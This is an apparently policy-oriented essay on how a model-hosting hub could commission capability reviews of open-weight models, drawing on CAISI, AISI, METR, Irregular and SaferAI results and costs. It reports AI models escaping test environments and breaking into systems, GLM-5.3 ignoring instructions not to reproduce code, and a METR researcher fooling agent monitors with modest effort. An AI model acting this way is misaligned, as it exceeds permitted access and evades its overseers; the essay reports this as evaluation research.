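AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, but the tests weren't identical.

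AsiaOne doesn't report how many attempts GLM-5.3 needed. A hub would want to know this, because an attack that rarely succeeds is much less useful against a live network than against a private copy of the target.

GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of Irregular's offensive tasks. In separate tests, it repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after the testers had told it not to. Irregular warned that a test that records only success would miss this rule-breaking. Recalling code also makes a score harder to interpret, because a model that remembers a published solution may do much worse against a target nobody has written about.

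Comparing the three models also suggests that a hub shouldn't use size to choose which uploads to review. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 has 750 billion, but GLM-5.3, the best attacker of the three, has only 320 billion, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Its smaller size should also make it cheaper for an attacker to run.

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology as well as hacking and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

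CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 recorded how often and how fully the model answered, but not whether its answers were right. SaferAI's biology result partly fills that gap, because a model that trails the leaders by a few months on biology tasks presumably gets many answers right. How much this should worry a hub depends on whether SaferAI's tasks resemble practical work with pathogens, and The Next Web doesn't describe them.

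SaferAI also has a public position on open weights. Its executive director, Henry Papadatos, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that an AI system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He may well be right, but if SaferAI failed a model, the developer would probably say that SaferAI had made up its mind beforehand. A hub could reduce this problem by agreeing on the tests and thresholds with SaferAI before either saw the model.

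### Did anyone finish before the weights were public?

None of these evaluators published a result before the weights came out. Irregular ran GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on machines it controlled, which normally means it already had the weights. Even CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. SaferAI's findings appeared after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

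GLM-5.3 came closest to being reviewed before publication, because selected security partners could use it during the two-week delay after its August 14 announcement. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese developer had previously justified a delayed open release publicly on safety grounds. But the partners' access was a capability review only if someone was looking for a reason to stop the release. Z.ai chose the partners and set the length of the delay. Anthropic reported its results in September, and Irregular's became public at the end of October, about two months after the weights were released.

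Evaluators can work to a release schedule if the developer gives them early access. METR and SecureBio both evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. Developers of open-weight models could offer the same access, and a hub could require it by not publishing an upload until the evaluator had finished. Two weeks would have been enough for some of the automated tests, but probably not for a thorough attempt to retrain the model for harmful uses.

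### When the tester sells a competing model

Anthropic has the staff, hardware and experience to test a rival's model better than most independent evaluators can. It also has an unreleased model to use as a baseline. In its September tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos, according to AsiaOne. Anthropic also found that fairly simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards.

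Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's main stated worry about open weights used to be theft of its intellectual property and is now safety. OpenAI has a similar interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong cyber capabilities three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

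Anthropic's result is still fairly credible, because other evidence supports it. Z.ai itself advertised GLM-5.3 as strong at hacking and, according to Axios, reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

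The 12% is also easier to check than the 14%. Anyone with suitable hardware can download GLM-5.3 and run a similar test, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. Outsiders could therefore establish whether GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker, but they would largely have to trust Anthropic on how close it comes to Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

In September, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Curi reports that some people think this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. A developer would be reluctant to give a competitor its weights before release, since the competitor could learn from them early. After release, this objection no longer applies, but it is too late to stop the model. A hub should probably treat a rival's findings as a good reason to commission a neutral test, not as grounds for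 removing the model.

### What METR added to Anthropic's own account

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public record of what an outsider can add to a developer's own report. Most of them concern misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, so they don't directly address a hub's question about misuse. But a hub that received a developer's safety report would also have to choose between accepting it and paying someone to check it.

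Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from any remaining problems.

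In October, METR published its assessment of that argument, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

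The difference in reasoning matters because the risk may stay low as models improve if safeguards keep it low, but if weak abilities keep it low, that lasts only until the next strong model. A hub that read only that both Anthropic and METR considered the risk low would miss this difference.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no tests and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

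A second review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A hub should therefore ask a developer for its estimate and the range around it, because a model described as "below the threshold" can be very nearly over it.

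METR had far more access for this second review, but it could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and tell readers which kinds of evidence were missing, but readers could not check much of its reasoning.

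Outsiders wouldn't have to take as much on trust with an open-weight model, because a second evaluator can repeat the first one's cyber tests and check the results. The developer would still want to protect details of its training, and an evaluator like SecureBio would still keep its biology questions private.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Because current models have to reason in text, METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do the same. An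 evaluator who only read Anthropic's description of the monitors couldn't have learned either of these things.

### Independence when the developer grants the access

In October, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises "employee-like access" and says METR will publish its assessment results. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

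Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

The objection about authority is strong against METR's role at Anthropic, but it would be much weaker at a hub. The hub already holds the uploaded files and decides whether to publish them. If it chose the evaluator and gave it the weights, the developer couldn't end the review without giving up publication on the hub.

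Personal ties would still be a problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

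Both sides have a point, because most people who know how to draw out a model's abilities learned it while working at the developers or with them. The bias could also hurt some of a hub's uploaders. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a Chinese developer could reasonably ask whether an evaluator with friends at American companies would judge its model the same way it judged OpenAI's gpt-oss. Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, might face the opposite suspicion. A hub could send a disputed model to two evaluators with different connections and compare their results.

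Hugging Face may soon be an evaluator itself, as Anthropic says the two companies are in early discussions about such a role. The work would give Hugging Face's staff useful experience. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. But a hub that evaluates one developer's models under contract and also decides whether to host that developer's competitors would have another conflict of interest.

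### Few people, and no agreed standard

The same few organisations are in high demand. METR has staff inside one developer, reviews other companies' reports, investigates incidents and does its own research. SecureBio works for OpenAI and Anthropic. A hub would compete with much richer clients for these evaluators' time, and even a rule that sent them only the few strongest models uploaded each month could overload them.

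Evaluators are also attractive targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Containing the tests is a separate problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in by a Claude model to the three already disclosed, all of them in tests that one partner had built.

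Hubs have no official list of evaluators, and no licence distinguishes an experienced team from one that started last month. Curi describes a race to become one of the trusted evaluators while the White House prefers the industry to police itself. Suggested candidates have included the consultancies and the programmer John Carmack.

A licence would first require a common standard, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to set one. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. Cotra therefore recommends that evaluators concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the quality of evaluators' work,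 and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

Cotra's argument concerns loss of control, where the science is youngest. Cyber testing is further along, because a program can check whether an attack worked. A hub could reasonably require cyber evaluators to publish their tasks, the number of attempts, the budget and the logs, except anything that would help an attacker. In biology, publishing the evidence would spread hazardous information, so other scientists couldn't check an evaluator's work the way Cotra wants.

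Accreditation would be most useful where the test questions are secret, because an accrediting body with permission to see them could examine them on everyone else's behalf. It could also give each applicant a model whose abilities it had already measured, and check whether the applicant found them. That would directly test an evaluator's skill at drawing out a model's abilities, which a hosting platform can't judge from a finished report. The accreditor would need virologists, so it would draw on the same small pool of experts as the evaluators.

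A hub would also benefit from names for different depths of review, because "independently evaluated" now covers different amounts of work. In October, METR read one internal report. In March, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it read an unredacted report with supporting material, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. For the pilot with four companies, it tested their most capable internal models. It now also has staff in Anthropic's offices.

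For an open-weight model, the grades of evaluation would depend less on access and more on effort. In the lowest grade, an evaluator would run public benchmarks on the model as released. A deeper review would remove the refusals, add tools and try several setups. The deepest would also retrain the model for harmful tasks and have specialists assess its answers. If evaluators stated which grade of review they had done, a hub could ask for the deepest only for models approaching the open-weight frontier. It would also know that a clean result from the lowest grade is only weak evidence of safety.

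## Government AI institutes

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI can draw on secret information that most hubs, nonprofits and AI companies never see, and they have already tested several of the strongest open-weight models on Hugging Face. They also came closer than any other evaluator to reviewing a model before it was hosted when they published a joint result on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026, four days before its developer released the weights. But neither can stop a release, and the US government has reportedly left open-weight models out of its new testing programme.

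### Staff and money

AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times profile, put its workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026 and its government funding at £360 million. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. In October, the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Neither source states the period its figure covers, so the figures don't give an annual budget.

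CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $11.0 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, while a letter from members of the U.S. House (2026) gives $10 million. If a specialist costs $250,000, which is a guess, $11 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computing. The administration has asked Congress for $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop (2026) reports.

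Money doesn't solve AISI's hiring problem either. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Some described the job to the Times as a tour of duty, which suggests they don't expect to stay long.

### Access to secrets, and what it costs a hub

Knowing what state weapons programmes tried and where they failed helps an evaluator judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work. Governments keep this information secret, but they can clear their own staff to see it. They can also store it on closed systems and prosecute people who leak it. They can protect hazardous test questions in the same way, whereas a private evaluator relies mostly on contracts and its own security.

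AISI is well placed for this. It recruits from Britain's intelligence agencies and works with them on emerging threats. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its current directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Developers also trust AISI with unreleased models. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model in April, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

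The drawback is that a hub might never learn the result. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. The arrangement in the United States is even less convenient for hubs. Senator Ted Budd (2026) summarises an executive order of June 2 that directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd doesn't mention hubs in his summary. The NSA could therefore conclude that an upload is dangerous while Hugging Face continues to distribute it.

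Budd wrote to the White House because of press reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He asked it to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. CAISI has since published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on July 17 and Kimi K3 on July 23, but these don't show whether it may still publish findings about American models.

AISI is a government institute, but it gets no information about how companies trained their leading models. If a model's weights are open, AISI's staff could remove its refusals and retrain it themselves, but they would still have to guess which dangerous subjects the developer had filtered out of the training data.

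### GLM-5.2: a thorough test, a month late

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, as any user could, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It finished testing on July 8 and published its results nine days later.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models. The table shows a selection of the scores, as percentages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
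|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing attack code) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on science questions but was well behind them on hacking and on CAISI's private programming test. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This put the model about six months behind overall but only four in hacking. A hub that looked only at the overall figure would have overestimated how much time it had.

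CAISI turned off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but it didn't test any model with its trained-in refusals removed. This probably made little difference for hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks where CAISI counted refusals. The omission matters more in biology, where CAISI's test also didn't check whether the answers were right.

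The published margins of error are also narrower than the real uncertainty. CAISI gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4, plus or minus 0.9. Six days later, the joint report on Kimi K3 gave the same model 24% on the same benchmark without explaining the change. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models, but it would change whether the model passed at a hub with a pass mark of, say, 23%.

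### Kimi K3: a result before the weights

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 as an online service and announced that the weights would be available to download by July 27. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's page on Hugging Face, showed a countdown to the release. With under seven hours left, it listed 1,821 users waiting for an email when the weights went up. For a launch like this, a hub knows the date in advance and would have time to arrange a test.

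AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on July 23. CAISI reports these results:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the 76.2% figure, which is an average for American models that the institutes didn't name. Those models ran their own code by exploiting an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models that the institutes had tested earlier completed it in six and seven.

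The institutes described Kimi K3 as "significantly below" the frontier, and Shen's report presented this as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. That is a fair reading of who leads, but a hub would be more interested in the comparison with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks available a month earlier. Kimi K3 beat it on both tests and was apparently the first open-weight model to finish The Last Ones in the institutes' tests. Under DeepSeek's release tiers, that would have put it in L2, where the developer has to do a further analysis before releasing the weights.

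The assessment was partial. It covered hacking but not biology. The institutes called it preliminary and estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI doesn't explain the difficulty. One possible reason is that testing a model on someone else's server means sending the test questions there, which an institute with secret questions would want to avoid. CAISI had run GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead of using Z.ai's service.

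Without the weights, the institutes also couldn't remove the model's refusals or train it further. Being unable to remove the refusals turned out to matter little, since Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Further training might have mattered more. Moonshot must have had finished weights by July 16, when it began serving the model, so it could have given an evaluator up to 11 days with them before their public release. A hub could make such early access a condition of hosting.

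The institutes did not say what score would have counted against release, and they made no recommendation on whether to release the weights. Moonshot released them on July 27 as planned, according to Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. Perhaps Moonshot would have released them the same day even after a much worse result, because nobody had agreed beforehand who would act on one, and four days left very little time to decide.

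When Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 24, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It published the weights on Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. The reduction is self-reported, and an evaluator would have to check whether a little further training restores the ability. The change also doesn't affect the original Kimi K3, which people had been downloading for three months.

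### How long open-weight models take to catch up

In July, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It found that open-weight models performed like frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI estimates the gap by finding the closed model whose results are most like the open-weight model's and counting the months between their releases. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at all four difficulty levels, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

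DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the headline suggests. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it came out. AISI has only a few simulated networks, so it treats them as weaker evidence for the gap than its short tasks. But the networks are more realistic tests, so open-weight models may lag further behind in whole attacks than in single skills.

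AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. It warned that the figure might not hold after the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, but the first evidence since then suggests that it may hold. Four months after Mythos Preview, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos in Anthropic's exploit tests. NIST's estimate of the gap was about the same.

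The gap between closed and open-weight models could help a hub plan its reviews. When a closed model passes a dangerous threshold, the hub could expect an open-weight model to pass it within a few months and book evaluators in the meantime. That is a better use of the gap than treating a model as safe because it only matches last winter's best models.

### Two months behind or eight: the dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

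The institutes' methods can also be disputed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's estimate rests on a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* gets an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

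p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fits all these values at once to a large table of results, which lets it compare models that took partly different tests. It then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points mean about three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. So where DeepSeek's data put its model level with Opus 4.6, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 about three times the odds.

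Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report. CAISI says it committed to its own set in advance and didn't pick tests by their results. The model was unlikely to have seen two of CAISI's tests in training. One of these was PortBench, the private programming test, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly ahead on the three mathematics tests.

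Fixing the tests in advance protects against cherry-picking, but it doesn't ensure that the subjects are weighted appropriately. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning, so those two tests made up 40% of the final figure. The model trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on one and 17 on the other. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. An evaluator could honestly have given mathematics and science more weight and found a smaller lag.

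CAISI's figure still seems the better guide, because developers naturally advertise the tests their models do well on, and private tests can't leak into training data. But a hub can't judge a model's risk from either figure, because overall ability mixes harmful skills with harmless ones. AISI's comparison on short hacking tasks put the same model five months behind, so DeepSeek V4 Pro was two, five or eight months behind the frontier, depending on who measured what. A hub should ask an institute for separate cyber and biology results and ignore the overall lag.

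### The American framework leaves out what hubs host

The June executive order led to a voluntary framework under which the US government reviews advanced models. The White House finalised it in August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said it would concentrate on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and wouldn't apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering open-weight models made by US companies. The government hadn't released the text by September 10, according to CBS News (2026), so outsiders can't check which description is right.

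The difference may not matter much in practice, because if the framework only concerns American developers, Chinese models fall outside it with or without an exemption. On either reading, the government's pre-release review does not cover the models that hubs host. CAISI can still test them, as it did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but it has to rely on public access or the developer's goodwill.

Britain's AISI has no regulatory power either. If Congress wrote CAISI's duties into law, that might strengthen its position, and would at least make it harder for a White House to stop it from publishing. Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a section on CAISI in their discussion draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

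### MacCarthy's case for including open-weight models

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption is a mistake. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, traces it partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign was aimed at proposals to restrict Chinese open models, and MacCarthy agrees that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea. But a developer that has to reduce a model's risks shouldn't escape that duty by making a separate business decision to publish the weights. (Nvidia's part in the campaign is awkward for Hugging Face, since Nvidia is about to own it.)

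MacCarthy's best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, the government would review 1.1, which Meta can still withdraw, but not 1.2, which Meta can't withdraw once its weights are out. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

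Critics object that safety controls on an open model are pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy cites a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI in which a Chinese model with its guardrails removed answered a request for help in starting a pandemic. Supporters of these controls reply that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation (training another model on their outputs), and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out.

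That reply is rather weak, because a closed model's developer controls who may fine-tune it and can cut off a customer who copies its outputs in bulk, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. A better answer is that the objection applies only to reviews that test safeguards, and a capability review doesn't test them. If anything, the ease of stripping safeguards from open-weight models is a reason to review them more strictly than closed ones.

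The harder objection is that a ban couldn't be enforced. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy answers that governments ban many things that some people still get, such as guns and images of child abuse. Users have to get a model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A ban would push the model into the corners of the internet where stolen credit cards are sold, and ordinary companies and users wouldn't go there.

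How well this works depends on the model and on who wants it. Kimi K3 is so large that almost anyone using it would have to rent powerful hardware, and a cloud company could refuse to provide it. GLM-5.3 is better at attacks but about a ninth of the size, so the same control would stop fewer people. A ban would also work better against many casual users than against a few determined groups, which are the main worry for biological weapons.

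Peng's objection is also about models that are already public. A review before hosting would come earlier, when there may be no copies to track down, but it would only work if the developer waited for the result instead of uploading the files to another hub. MacCarthy accepts that companies and servers outside American jurisdiction are the real gap, and proposes to close it by cooperating with China on narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The US and China had planned AI safety talks for September, and MacCarthy thinks the US would have more leverage in them if every model, open or closed, had to pass a safety review to enter the American market.

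If MacCarthy's proposal became law, hubs such as Hugging Face would no longer have to decide which models are too dangerous. They would check whether a model had passed the institute's evaluation and refuse it if it hadn't, which they could do without virologists on staff. But the institute's judgement would then matter far more, and so would which government runs it.

### Whose institute

Hugging Face hosts models from developers worldwide, and many of the strongest come from China. CAISI, whose listed tasks include analysing Chinese models, doesn't claim to be neutral between countries. Gates and Szakal describe the purpose of its requested budget increase as speeding up the adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors," alongside testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

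CAISI also tests for things unrelated to physical danger. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it measured how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which was about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. Some customers will want to know this, but a Chinese developer that sees it in the same report as the hacking scores could reasonably wonder whether CAISI is looking for danger or for material to use against it. A hub that commissions a review should ask for only the danger tests.

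An institute that wants to show its own country in the lead has an incentive to understate the abilities of foreign models, though people usually expect a national rival to exaggerate their danger. A finding that Chinese models are far behind, for example, is good news for American companies. In a danger test, understating a model's abilities would be worse for a hub than exaggerating them, because it would make a capable model look safe. No published evidence shows that CAISI has done this. Outsiders can repeat its ExploitBench runs on the Chinese models, but they would need CAISI's permission to see PortBench or the biology questions.

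Working with AISI helps because both governments would have to make the same error, though they are close allies. Britain also has commercial ties to AI companies. Its planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the developers of open-weight models. The lab is separate from AISI and is meant to detect biological threats rather than test models. AISI has shown some care about conflicts of interest. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining.

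Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, so a hub that wanted a second opinion on a model's cyber abilities could ask an institute in a country with different interests. A second opinion on biological risks would be harder to get, because governments are unlikely to share hazardous questions with a rival's institute. Each institute would probably use its own questions, and the hub would have to compare their verdicts without seeing the evidence for them.

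CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give a hub useful evidence about Chinese uploads. Under the reported exemption, however, American open-weight models from Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI would arrive without any government test. A hub that relied on the institutes would then hold Chinese developers to a standard that it had no evidence to apply to American ones. Chinese developers could respond by moving their uploads to a Chinese hub such as ModelScope, where neither AISI nor CAISI has any say.

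## What one review costs and how long it takes

The costs of a capability review are computing, tests that must be replaced over time, and specialists to run the tests and interpret the results. The review also delays the model's release. The computing cost is the easiest to estimate, and it is small for a single model.

### Pricing AISI's cyber tests

AISI published enough detail about its July 2026 tests of open-weight models to work out a price. The limits it set for The Last Ones, its simulated company network, and for its short tasks give the most tokens a model could use:

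- Network: 10 runs × 100 million = 1 billion tokens
- Short tasks: 70 tasks × 5 attempts × 2.5 million = 875 million tokens

The total is 1.875 billion tokens, or 18.75 times the limit for one network run. AISI gives a price for such a run, so the whole set would cost:

| Model | One network run | Whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | about $1,600 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | about $860 |
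| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | about $22 |

These totals use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and warns that real costs may vary. They exclude the cost of extra elicitation. They also assume that a token costs the same in a short task as in a network run, which probably makes the totals too low.

AISI reports that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task on a group of tasks it always solved. At the network price, the full 2.5 million tokens would cost $1.15. The reported cost is probably higher because the software resends the model's earlier work at every step of a long run, and providers charge for that text again, though at a low rate. When CAISI sets token limits for its own tests, it counts each token the model writes in full and each reread token at 2%. AISI doesn't say whether the $6.12 covers one attempt or all five. The whole set would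 cost about $2,600 for GLM-5.2 if that figure covers one attempt and about $890 if it covers five. The harder tasks probably cost more, but $2,600 is less than a specialist's pay for a week.

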